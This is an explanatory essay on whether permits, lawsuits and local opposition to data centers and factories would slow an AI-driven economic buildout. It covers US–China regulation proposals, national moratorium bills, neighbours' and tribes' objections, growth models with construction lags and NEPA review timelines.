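In Plan A the United States proposes joint regulation of AI. China agrees because it shares some of the same fears and because an enforced tie suits the side that is losing the race. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them into data centers that both sides can audit. The planners estimate that this would cover 98.5 percent of existing chips.

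Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. A third country that wanted an automated economy would therefore have trouble getting the computers to run it, which partly answers Binder's point that two countries can't police the whole world.

Plan A also limits physical growth. If the US and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew at 150 and 100 percent a year respectively, the US economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years, and China could not feel safe. The governments therefore agree to confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that they all monitor. Alexander notes that this would also keep 200-storey factories away from people's homes.

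So the zones appear even without a race, and output in Plan A still grows by double- or triple-digit percentages each year. The agreement removes the military reason for haste, which would leave more room for environmental limits and for neighbours to have a say, but officials would still have to approve new plants much faster than they do today.

Such a deal might not last. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years and that the last American–Russian arms treaty expired in 2026. A deal could be just as hard to reach as to keep, because the leading country has the least to gain from it. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, China offers large concessions for a pause and most of the American public wants to negotiate, but the president continues the race because the United States is winning.

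### Race talk as a way to win exemptions

Companies have an interest in telling governments that they are in a race and that regulation would make them lose it. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", based on the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China.

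Abiri was writing about safety rules for AI systems, and part of the argument doesn't apply to buildings. Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last, so a government that gives up safeguards for speed gains very little. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But a rival can copy a model much faster than it can copy a power plant, so a lead in factories should last longer.

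The worry about motives applies here too. A developer who wants to avoid noise limits or the cost of grid upgrades has the same reason to mention China as one who can't get power in time. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the exemption would get the site running sooner. If the site is waiting four years for a substation, waiving the noise rules saves the company money but doesn't help national security.

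Abiri's account doesn't make waivers less likely, though. Officials who find talk of a race persuasive or convenient may waive rules long before an industrial race exists.

### What would count for or against the view

People who hold this view say that governments will waive the rules once the stakes are clear. They can then easily excuse any failure to act by saying the stakes weren't clear yet, so a fair test would define "clear" in advance. One reasonable marker is that robot factories are visibly multiplying in a rival country.

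The best evidence that governments will waive the rules in an AI race would be a government that overrode a town's refusal when that refusal was actually holding up a project, and kept the override in place through lawsuits and an election. Waivers on remote land where nobody opposed building would be much weaker evidence. The BAAJA is also weak evidence, since it cuts back NEPA review, which many data centers on private land never face.

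The view would look wrong if county votes still stopped large plants several years after the marker, or if leaders kept answering security fears with limits on their own AI companies. A verified agreement between the United States and China that held for several years would count against the race premise in particular. The failure of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is also evidence against the view, because its supporters made the China argument to Congress and still lost, but it is weak evidence because no one had yet seen an automated economy.

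## The view that slow approval protects people and should be kept

Many people who defend permits think a company should have to wait while officials check its plans and the people nearby respond, even if waiting is expensive. This is a view about what ought to happen, not a prediction about whether permits will slow an AI buildout or whether governments will waive them. Someone can expect governments to waive every rule in an AI race and still think it would be wrong.

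People often conflate the claims that a project harms its neighbours, that the public should decide whether it goes ahead, and that AI should develop more slowly. Each can be true without the others. A family beside a data center may want quieter fans and have no opinion about AI, while an AI researcher may want fewer data centers everywhere, even where they disturb no one.

### What neighbours say they lose

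Susan Jurges lives across the street from a data center campus in West Jordan, Utah. In Moilanen's *‘I literally just leave my house’* (2026), a Salt Lake Tribune story, she says the first thing she lost was her view of the Oquirrh Mountains, over a field where goats used to roam. Residents there also struggle with a constant hum and generator noise.

Similar complaints come up nationally. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reports that people who told Gallup they opposed a local data center worried about its energy and water use, higher utility bills, diesel exhaust and noise, which at some sites carries for hundreds of feet. *How data centres disrupt the lives of local communities* (Gour, Maibach and Ortiz, 2026) argues that poorer families suffer most from these effects.

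Much of the anger is about fairness, because neighbours live with the noise while the profits go to a company based elsewhere. In August 2026 Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia visited the proposed site of an OpenAI data center and then called for a statewide moratorium. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the pause would end only for projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, cause pollution or noise, or involve secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals. A developer could in principle meet all of these terms.

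Supporters of data centers reply that some of the gains are local. *Seattle's data center moratorium* (The Seattle Times, 2026) describes Quincy, Washington, which used its larger tax base to build a high school, a hospital and a fire station. Over a decade its poverty rate roughly halved and property-tax rates fell by about 70 percent. The article also cites an analysis of 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024, which found that private employment rose 4 to 5 percent over five to six years and real wages rose 3 to 4 percent.

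Those gains are substantial, but they are county averages. A retired couple living next to a data center gets the noise but no wage increase. The effects were also largest where several data centers clustered together, so a town with a single site would probably gain less than Quincy did.

### What review is meant to catch

Environmental lawyers want to find such harms before construction, while a developer can still move a building or choose another site. Gumm (2026) reports in *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices* that more than 120 legal scholars urged the House of Representatives in November 2026 to amend or reject the BAAJA. In their letter, published by the Center for Progressive Reform (2026), the scholars objected that developers could sue to force fast approvals, while communities could not get a court to pause a project that broke environmental review law. A duty to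 study a project offers little protection if construction can start even when an agency neglects that duty.

The scholars made a similar complaint about Congress, which held no hearing on the bill and gave the 575 federally recognised tribes about two days to read a 494-page substitute before a key Senate vote.

Tribes have their own reason to defend review. Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act makes federal agencies consider how a project would affect historic places and consult tribes that attach religious or cultural importance to them. After the president signed the BAAJA, the National Congress of American Indians (NCAI, 2026) said the law weakens this consultation. *Affordability and jobs act would gut tribal consultation process, leaders warn* (Schafer, 2026) quotes Joey Sanchez, chairman of the All Pueblo Council of Governors, accusing Congress of trading tribal protections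 for speed.

Some people who don't oppose development also demand consultation. The MHA Nation in North Dakota, whose reservation has oil wells across it, and the Northern Arapaho Tribe both insisted on it, as Buffalo's Fire reported in *'Oil and gas' tribes begin voicing opposition to BAAJA* (2026).

NCAI and its partners argue in *Native Organizations to Congress* (2026) that nobody can replace a sacred place once it is gone. This is probably the best argument for accepting delay, because a data center can still open after a review that saves a burial ground. Suppose one project in 50 would destroy something irreplaceable, and review catches it in time. Whether the whole system is worth keeping then depends on whether preventing that loss justifies delaying the other 49 projects, whose reviews find nothing serious.

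An industrial explosion would make each delay more costly, but it would also make review more valuable, because builders would break ground on many more sites each year and have less time to learn from mistakes at earlier ones. The costs and benefits of review are hard to compare even now, because hardly anyone records what a developer would have planned without it.

### Clean power, wealthy objectors and bans that move the project

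Environmental review can delay a transmission line for wind power as well as a gas pipeline. The legal scholars say they support building clean energy and transmission quickly, but they deny that this requires weaker review. The median environmental impact statement took 2.2 years in 2024, 28 percent less than in 2020. Federal regulators can already approve transmission lines in certain corridors when states refuse or delay. Sovereign Energy (2026), an Indigenous clean-energy group, also opposed the BAAJA.

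These are reasonable answers at today's growth rates. They are less convincing if output doubles every year, as Binder expects after AGI. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest reviews take, and a single late transmission line can delay every wind farm that depends on it.

Another objection is that well-off people make the most use of a process that is open to everyone. Fighting a project takes free time, confidence and often a lawyer, so wealthy districts may push unwanted buildings into poorer ones. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a related argument from the left, that moratoria are "not in my backyard" politics and would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are meant to stop. It calls instead for democratic oversight of AI.

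Local opposition can help poorer neighbourhoods as well as wealthy ones. In Elyria-Swansea, a historically disadvantaged part of Denver, a developer planned a data center that would use as much electricity as nearly 20,000 homes. The local backlash helped prompt the mayor and council members to propose a citywide pause, according to E&E News' *The data center debate comes to Denver*. One success doesn't show that poorer neighbourhoods usually win, but abolishing hearings would do little to help them, because wealthy residents would still have lawyers and contacts at city hall.

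Earlier and clearer notice would do more to protect residents, who can't object to a project they don't know about. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) points to a guide from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, that teaches officials to recognise a data center application behind a vague label such as "light industrial" or a little-known company name.

The third common objection is that a local ban only moves the project. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* acknowledges that this happens, citing a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. It adds that a data center can raise bills for every customer of the same utility, including people in towns that had no vote. The institute therefore wants a federal moratorium. The mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, which adopted a five-year moratorium, writes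 in Common Dreams' *Your Town or City Can Be the Next* (2026) that state and local measures are the best protection available until Congress acts.

A ban that sends a project to the next county works for neighbours who wanted quiet, but does almost nothing for people who want AI to develop more slowly.

### Slowing AI by limiting its buildings

Some people want a slower buildout because they fear what AI will do. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, addressed partly to effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, argues that a deliberate policy of slowing down is one of the most reliable ways to reduce the risk. Data centers are a natural target because they are large, few and hard to hide. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing AI, accepts that a government could shut down the supply chain that ends in data centers,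 though doing so would be very damaging.

Senator Bernie Sanders has made this case most prominently in Congress. In a February 2026 statement from his office, he agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity prices but said these weren't the only reasons for a moratorium. He also feared that AI would eliminate tens of millions of jobs and might escape human control. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a national pause. They wanted to slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

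The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled servers. Nobody could build or upgrade one until Congress had passed laws that did all of the following:

- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth it creates with the public;
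- ensure that new data centers don't raise bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs;
- let affected communities approve or reject each data center.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The conditions cover all three claims, so a Congress that dealt only with electricity bills could not lift it.

Omaar (2026), of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objects to this bundling in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*. Omaar argues that fears about human survival, household bills and jobs don't lead to a halt in construction if people pursue them in good faith. The objection is strong on household bills, because Congress could make developers pay instead. It is weaker for someone who thinks AI is moving too fast, since fewer data centers would mean less computing.

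Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026 with nine cosponsors. On November 17, after the midterm elections, several current and incoming House Democrats renewed the call for a pause, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Newsweek reports that Republican senator Josh Hawley had also called for one. The bill still lacks support from the political centre. Leicht notes that Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected it within hours of its introduction.

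How much a pause would slow AI is also uncertain. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post by someone who takes the danger of AI seriously, argues that existing data centers would keep running and researchers would learn to use them better. A year's freeze might then delay the most advanced AI by only a few months. At the rates of software improvement that Erdil and Besiroglu cited, the same machines could do about 1.7 to 2.5 times as much useful work after a year. The bill's ban on upgrades would lengthen the delay somewhat if it stopped companies from putting newer chips in existing data centers.

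A reader of the LessWrong post also warned that if AI methods kept improving during a pause, the computing power that arrived afterwards could produce a sudden jump to systems nobody knew how to handle. The reader thought a pause would help only if people used it for safety research, and doubted that they would.

The findings in the Sanders bill mention that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would support slowing down, but both made this conditional on others doing the same. The bill would address this by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Leicht doubts this would work for long, because chip supply chains could move. He thinks a pause needs an enforceable treaty, and expects that hurried politicians would pass the popular domestic part and leave the treaty for later. He would start with transparency rules and independent audits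 of AI companies, then add narrower restrictions where the audits found problems.

The LessWrong post also favors a treaty, but concedes that a pause of 6 to 12 months might help by pushing important decisions to a later and more competent administration. If so, the case for a pause depends less on how much it slows AI than on whether governments would do anything useful with the time.

### What each remedy would settle

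A law that made data centers pay for their own power would address much of the neighbours' complaint, but not the worry about AI. Congress has considered several versions, including a proposal by Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal to make data centers bring their own power source. In September 2026 a Senate Democrat blocked a House-passed bill to protect other customers from data centers' energy costs, saying it didn't go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, 2026).

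Even if such a law kept everyone's bill from rising, residents in West Jordan would still hear the generators. Some neighbours might be worse off, because data centers that supply their own power often do so with gas turbines, as xAI did in Southaven. The law wouldn't slow AI development, and could speed it up, since towns would have one less reason to refuse a data center.

| Measure | Does it protect neighbours? | Does the public decide? | Does AI go slower? |
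|---|---|---|---|
| Developers pay for power and grid upgrades | From higher bills, but not from noise or exhaust | No | No |
| Noise limits and wide setbacks | From most noise | No | Hardly |
| Towns may refuse a project | Yes, in towns that refuse | Yes, locally | Only if most towns refuse |
| National moratorium | From new sites | Through Congress, but willing towns can't say yes | Yes, perhaps by months |
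| Federal approval of AI products | No | Through federal officials | Release does; training may not |

How much a ratepayer law would reduce the opposition depends on what people object to. The researcher Andy Masley reviewed polls and concluded that bills and noise, rather than distrust of AI or big technology companies, mainly drive the backlash, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026). That conflicts with the Brookings view that land-use fights stand in for anxiety about AI. If Masley is right, people who want AI to slow down are relying on allies whom developers could satisfy with quieter fans and cheaper electricity. Local complaints and the campaign to slow AI do overlap in places. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes an October protest outside OpenAI's office where activists demanding a pause in AI development carried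 signs about water.

A moratorium can also block a data center that a town wants. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* explains that Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in 2026, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a project with strong community support. Anyone who thinks residents should decide has a reason to agree with that veto. The Sanders bill would give communities the right to approve or reject a data center, but only after the national pause ended.

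## How models of AI-driven growth treat regulatory delay

A two-year wait for permits matters much more in an economy that could double every few months than in one that doubles every 20 years. The argument over permits therefore depends partly on how fast an AI-driven economy would grow without constraints. Several economic models are designed to estimate this, but most give regulation little or no role. Some omit it, some treat it only as a caveat, and one has a general cost of building quickly that could include it. Damon Binder comes closest to testing the effect of regulatory delay, by varying how long buildings take to finish.

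### Models that leave permits out

Many models of takeoff start from computing power. One of the best known is the "compute-centric" model in Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) builds on its central idea in an online simulation of AI and the world economy, designed for Epoch AI. In both models, AI can do more of the economy's tasks as developers train it with more "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson's "FLOP gap" is the distance between the compute at which AI starts to affect the economy significantly and the compute at which it can do every task.

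Suppose the gap in effective compute is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. If effective compute doubles every six months, AI crosses the gap in five years. If slow permits for data centers stretched the doubling time to nine months, crossing it would take seven and a half years. Permits can affect the result indirectly, but the framework, as *GATE* sets it out, does not include any requirement for permission.

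Effective compute would keep growing even under a complete freeze on new hardware, because software would keep improving. *GATE* assumes that about 30 percent of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Even with that loss, effective compute would double every 13 to 38 months at the rates of software progress that Erdil and Besiroglu cited. Software progress would probably slow, though, since researchers need computers for experiments.

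Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Each of these feedback loops has a delay. Training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months, while building chip factories probably takes longest, and permits add to that time.

### Regulation as a caveat

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) mention regulation once. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold, and they note that regulation would affect how quickly this happened. They don't mention regulation in the next stage, when robots would take over the physical work and build more robots, although that stage needs the most new factories.

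Davidson and Hadshar estimate, using two methods, that the number of robots might double in about a year at first. The first method starts from US manufacturing, which produces about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so factories might reproduce themselves in about two years. Good AI management could cut that by a factor of two to four, though some of the gain would go on other costs. The second starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but doubling that fast would mean building factories in weeks. Factories usually take one to two years to build, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate.

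Construction time does affect their answer, but they think it matters little in the end because ambitious builders have finished complex factories in under a year. Tesla's plant in Shanghai, for example, took 168 days. That shows how fast crews can build once they have a site, but it is weak evidence of how long another government would take to provide one.

Erdil and Besiroglu discussed regulation but left it out of their equations. They did model delay in general. In one version of their model, the stock of AI workers grows with an average of past investment instead of responding at once, and growth falls only slightly. This result doesn't carry over directly to permits, because a legal waiting period has a minimum length, while averaging lets some of the investment take effect almost immediately.

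### A price for building quickly

*GATE* includes a friction that could stand in for permits. If *K* is the world's stock of buildings and equipment and *I* is the amount that investors add in a year, the bill comes to

*I* + *aI*² / (2*K*),

where *a* measures how hard it is to hurry. Epoch AI sets *a* at one year and lets users choose anything from six months to two years.

If investors spend as much in one year as the whole existing stock is worth, about 73 percent of the money becomes new capital at the default setting, and the rest goes to the cost of building quickly. At the two-year setting, 62 percent still becomes new capital. The paper's explanatory note gives about 70 percent as the share lost, but the formula implies that roughly 70 percent becomes new capital.

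*GATE* treats this friction as a cost, so an investor who pays enough gets the factory at once, whereas permits often impose a delay. The default value of *a* also comes from ordinary times. Epoch AI drew on studies including one of the British economy from 1970 to 2000, which put *a* between one and three years. That estimate presumably reflects whatever planning delays British firms faced, but those firms weren't trying to double their factories every year.

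The cost of building faster rises more steeply for chips and data centers. Epoch AI justifies this partly with a figure from a 2021 policy brief, *No Permits, No Fabs*: chip factories often take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. The model may therefore already account for some permitting problems through higher costs.

*GATE* also assumes that one benevolent planner makes every investment decision for the whole world, without needing approval from local bodies such as county boards. Users can cap the size of AI training runs or tax hardware, and Epoch AI says later versions may include rules against automating certain jobs, such as a judge's, but none of these policies restricts where to build.

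Another setting, for an input whose supply is fixed, could represent a shortage of permitted land. It has no effect by default. At the top of its range, multiplying labour and capital by 1,000 would multiply output by only about 126.

### Binder's test of slow construction

Moorhouse summarises his podcast interview with Binder as showing roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Binder's written calculations support part of this claim. They have no scenario called "heavy regulation", but they vary the delay between paying for a building and being able to use it.

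*The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. From these, Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and owners reinvested everything it made. With plants running around the clock, and before any allowance for lags, output would double in about ten and a half months. The lags then lengthen this as follows:

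| Effective lag on buildings | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 17 months |

If heavy regulation adds a year or two to every building, "roughly annual" is a fair description, though generous for the bottom of the table. The table's lags apply only to buildings, and machines arrive without delay. Adding a six-month lag on machines to the two-year lag on buildings lowers the growth rate to 0.46. Binder also counts the effective lag as about half the construction time because builders spend the money gradually, so a two-year lag represents about four years of construction.

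Consumption affects the doubling time at least as much as these lags do. When Binder allows for modest lags, costlier mining and energy, and owners who spend part of what they make, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years. None of Binder's calculations includes the possibility that a county refuses a plant outright.

A law banning new gas and coal plants could slow growth about as much as a two-year lag on every building, even if officials approved solar farms immediately. Binder's series estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would grow at 0.45 a year on solar power and batteries, or 0.50 on nuclear power, compared with 0.79 on today's fuels. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader in the comments that this isn't enough.

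Binder's faster estimates assume that permits take no time. A later instalment of the series lets factories use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and older, more labour-intensive methods, and its central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. That estimate assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory and administrative time and that builders match the fastest construction on record. Binder also leaves out the multi-year backlogs for turbines and transformers, because they reflect queues, not manufacturing time. The estimate is a useful measure of what factories could do, but it can't show that growth would be that fast under regulation.

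In the fastest-growing version of Binder's modeled economy, construction makes up 19.5 percent of output and data centers only 0.5 percent, so delays to mines, steelworks and machinery plants would slow physical growth far more than the same delays to data centers. In the comments, Binder argues that the economy can make up for long lead times in a small industry such as chipmaking by building more capacity. A reader doubted that money could do this for such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after a few doublings. Extra spending would not overcome a ban on new chip factories.

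### What a fixed wait does to growth

A simple equation shows why the same wait does more harm at higher speeds. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses one of the same form for construction lags. Suppose new capital arrives a time τ after someone orders it, and the size of each order depends on how much capital exists when the order goes in. Then

*K*′(*t*) = *s* · *K*(*t* − τ).

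Here *K*(*t*) is the amount of capital at time *t*, *K*′(*t*) is how fast it is growing, and *s* is the growth rate it would have with no wait.

To find the growth rate with a wait, suppose capital grows steadily at some rate *g*, so that *K*(*t*) = *K*₀*e*^(*gt*). Substituting this into both sides gives

*gK*₀*e*^(*gt*) = *sK*₀*e*^(*gt*)*e*^(−*g*τ),

and dividing by *K*₀*e*^(*gt*) leaves

*g* = *s* · *e*^(−*g*τ).

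The last term is the price of waiting. It shows how much smaller the economy was when the orders went in.

If an economy would double every year with no wait, *s* is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. With a two-year wait, it doubles every two years instead, so *g* is 0.347. The economy doubles once during the wait, so the orders being filled now were placed when it was half its present size. It therefore grows at half the no-wait rate, or 0.693 / 2 = 0.347.

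A two-year regulatory delay would slow an economy that otherwise doubles every month to doubling every eight months. At that pace, the economy doubles three times during the delay, so the projects being completed now were ordered when it was one-eighth its present size. Growth therefore runs at one-eighth its undelayed speed.

| Doubling time with no wait | With a six-month wait | With a two-year wait |
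|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20.3 years | 21.3 years |
| 4 years | 4.3 years | 5.2 years |
| 1 year | 1.3 years | 2 years |
| 6 months | 9.4 months | 16.5 months |
| 1 month | 3.4 months | 8 months |

In the top row, where growth is roughly at today's rate, a two-year wait lengthens the doubling time by 7 percent. In the bottom row, the same wait makes growth eight times slower. People who say permits hardly matter and people who say they would be a disaster could both be right if they assume different growth rates.

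In this equation, if the regulatory wait is shorter than about 1.4 times the economy's actual doubling time, speeding up factories by a given percentage increases growth more than cutting the wait by the same percentage. If the wait is longer than that, cutting it helps more. In the monthly case, factories that worked twice as fast would cut the doubling time from 8 months to 6.5, while halving the wait would cut it to 5.1.

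Regulatory delay matters in Davidson and Hadshar's analysis because they expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. If robots improve at the same pace as the whole economy has, the growth rate doubles about every three doublings of the robot population. Starting from a one-year doubling time, 12 doublings would take about five and a half years. With a two-year wait on all new capital, they would take roughly 15 years. The comparison is rough because it assumes steady growth within each stage, but the delay removes most of the speed-up that better robots would bring.

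### When the rule is a cap

Under a delay, growth stays exponential. Under a cap it becomes linear. If officials let builders add no more than a fixed amount *c* each year, capital follows

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ + *ct*,

however good the factories become.

If the cap on annual additions equals today's entire capital stock, capital can double in the first year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. After ten years there is about 11 times as much capital as at the start. Doubling every two years, as in the case with a two-year wait, would give 32 times as much, and doubling every year would give 1,024 times. The cap therefore allows a doubling in the first year but limits growth over the decade far more than the two-year wait does.

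A cap can also look like a delay at first. If a permit office can decide 100 applications a year and receives 100 in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, it will have decided 400 by the end of the fourth year, and 1,100 will be waiting. The last applicant would wait 11 years, even though officials are working as fast as before under the same rules. Such an office needs more staff, or fewer applications that each cover a larger project. A legal deadline alone would do little.

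*GATE* lets users cap the size of a training run, but a limit on total construction would slow growth far more. Binder's lag table is reassuring only if regulation delays construction rather than limiting how much gets built.

### When a small region builds faster

Differences between regions can matter even if most of the world keeps its rules. Suppose one region has 10 percent of the world's capital and doubles it every year, and the rest of the world has 90 percent and doubles it every two years because of a two-year wait. After *t* years the small region has 0.1 × 2^*t* and the rest has 0.9 × 2^(*t*/2). They are equal when

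2^(*t*/2) = 9,

which gives *t* = 2 × log₂ 9, or about 6.3 years. By then each has about eight times as much capital as the whole world had at the start. After ten years the small region has 78 percent of the total.

Arithmetic like this underlies the claim that governments will waive their rules in an AI race. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the large, slower region's wait were six months instead of two years, it would double every 1.3 years, and the small region would need about 13.6 years to overtake it. If instead the faster region had a six-month wait and the slower one kept its two-year wait, overtaking would take almost 12 years. A modest reform would therefore keep the large region ahead for much longer, even if it still grew more slowly than the small one.

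A region that starts with 1 percent of the world's capital would take about 13 years to overtake the rest, only about twice as long as one that starts with 10 percent. This assumes that the region could get everything it needs for yearly doubling from the start, and that capital doesn't move between regions. If owners in the slower region moved their money to the faster one, factories would shift sooner, but the slower region's citizens would still own many of them.

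### What weakens the illustration

The equation assumes that companies apply only for what they could afford to build on the day they apply. But a company that expects to grow can apply early, which is easier than building early because a pending application requires some land and legal fees but little construction spending. If every company correctly predicted its needs two years ahead, a two-year wait for permits wouldn't slow growth once the first approvals came through.

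At yearly doubling, that means applying for four times as much as a company can build now. Many companies could do this, though a flood of speculative applications would slow the queue and a town might object to the size of the request. At monthly doubling, a company would have to apply for nearly 17 million times as much as it can build now. Planning ahead can therefore remove much of the delay in Binder's one-year case, but it can't stop delay from limiting the very fast growth that Davidson and Hadshar think might come later.

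If one permit for a large campus covers 16 times a company's present capacity, the company can double its capacity four times before it needs another. Those doublings take four years if capacity doubles every year, and four months if it doubles every month. The company can also apply for its next campus permit while it fills the present campus.

Building in phases also helps with construction, but larger projects still tend to take longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI finished its 300-megawatt Colossus data center in 122 days, while one to two years is more typical. Epoch AI estimated one to three years for sites above a gigawatt and four to five years for Meta's Hyperion project. If lead times grow with project size, the true τ rises during the buildout, and the table of waits is too optimistic for the later stages.

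Many projects also avoid the wait for approval. Companies can put new chips or robots into buildings that already have permission, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the first wave of robots to come from existing factories that switch to making them. Owners can also run existing plants through the night. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, moving from today's working hours to round-the-clock operation raises the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.79 a year. This is a one-time gain, and some plants would need new air permits to run longer hours.

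Fast growth could increase the number of permits companies need. Binder expects companies in a rapidly growing economy to prefer cheap buildings that wear out quickly, because a factory designed to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible part of a much larger economy. Each replacement might then need a new approval, unless officials let owners rebuild on the same site without one.

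Uneven delays slow growth less than uniform delays with the same average, because projects approved quickly start producing early and their output can be invested in more projects. An economy that would double every month without delays doubles every 8 months if every project waits two years. It doubles every 4.6 months if waits average two years but many are short and a few very long, as with the kind of averaging that Erdil and Besiroglu used. For an economy that would double every year without delays, the difference is small, with a doubling time of 1.8 years instead of 2. The share of projects approved quickly therefore matters more to the speed of a very fast buildout than the average delay does.

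Regulatory delays may also shrink as a technology becomes more valuable. Erdil and Besiroglu leave open whether they do so in a regular way, and whether governments have often spent decades blocking innovations worth ten times a rich country's output. If delays do shrink, the worst outcomes in the table would never occur, because governments would shorten the wait as growth sped up. They would have to shorten it a great deal, though, because even a one-month approval would slow an economy that could double every month to doubling about every seven weeks.

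## How much time approvals and lawsuits add in practice

The two-year wait in those equations was a round number. Researchers have measured real waits mainly for federal environmental reviews and the lawsuits that follow them, because federal agencies publish dated documents. Zoning votes and state air permits matter more for most data centers but are harder to count, so the evidence on them comes mostly from individual projects.

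### Why the figures for federal review disagree

The impact statements that agencies finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. But the White House put NEPA review at about 4.5 years for energy projects, according to AiSeek's *Trump signs BAAJA, targeting energy reviews that take about 4.5 years* (2026), and a December 2026 Associated Press story, MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), said it often takes five years or more.

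Much of the gap comes from the choice between a mean and a median. Suppose five reviews take 2, 2, 2.5, 3 and 13 years. The median is 2.5 years, but the 13-year review raises the mean to 4.5. Real reviews are similarly lopsided. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. Agencies finished 542 within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

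The figures also have different end points. CEQ's headline number covers the time from the official notice that a review is starting to the final statement. The agency then has to issue its decision, which typically takes another three months.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 4.5 years | Mean, notice to decision, all project types, 2010–2018 |
| 3.8 years | Mean, notice to decision, all project types, 2021–2024 |
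| 2.8 years | Median, notice to final statement, all project types, 2019–2024 |
| 2.5 years | Median, notice to decision, all project types, 2021–2024 |
| 2.2 years | Median, notice to final statement, all project types, 2024 |

The White House's figure of 4.5 years matches the top row. If it comes from there, it is an old average that includes highways and land management plans, and is a poor guide to energy projects today. The Associated Press did not say what sample its five-year figure came from. AM 590 The Answer's *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews* had earlier cited an unnamed study for "nearly five years", which is probably the same average rounded up.

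*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) has the best recent figures for energy projects. It analyzes a large federal collection of NEPA documents for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes zero-emission energy. Impact statements took a median of 33 months for all low-carbon projects, including nuclear plants and transmission lines, and 21 months for solar. Environmental assessments took a median of 10 months, though another breakdown of the same data gives nearly 14 months for ordinary ones. The dates came from the text of the documents and many were missing, so these medians are approximate.

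About 91 percent of the roughly 32,000 energy reviews in the collection were categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. That percentage makes the system look faster than it is for builders, because many exclusions cover research grants and administrative tasks, and a few large projects can matter more than thousands of small ones.

Counting only completed reviews also makes the process look slightly faster than it is, because CEQ leaves out reviews that agencies withdrew and can't yet include those still under way. But CEQ doesn't subtract months when the developer changed the plans or ran out of money, so some of the time in its medians would have passed without NEPA.

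### Attempts to make reviews shorter

Since 2023 the law has limited environmental impact statements to two years and environmental assessments to one. Only 41 percent of the impact statements agencies finished in 2024 had taken two years or less, though most of those reviews began before the limit existed.

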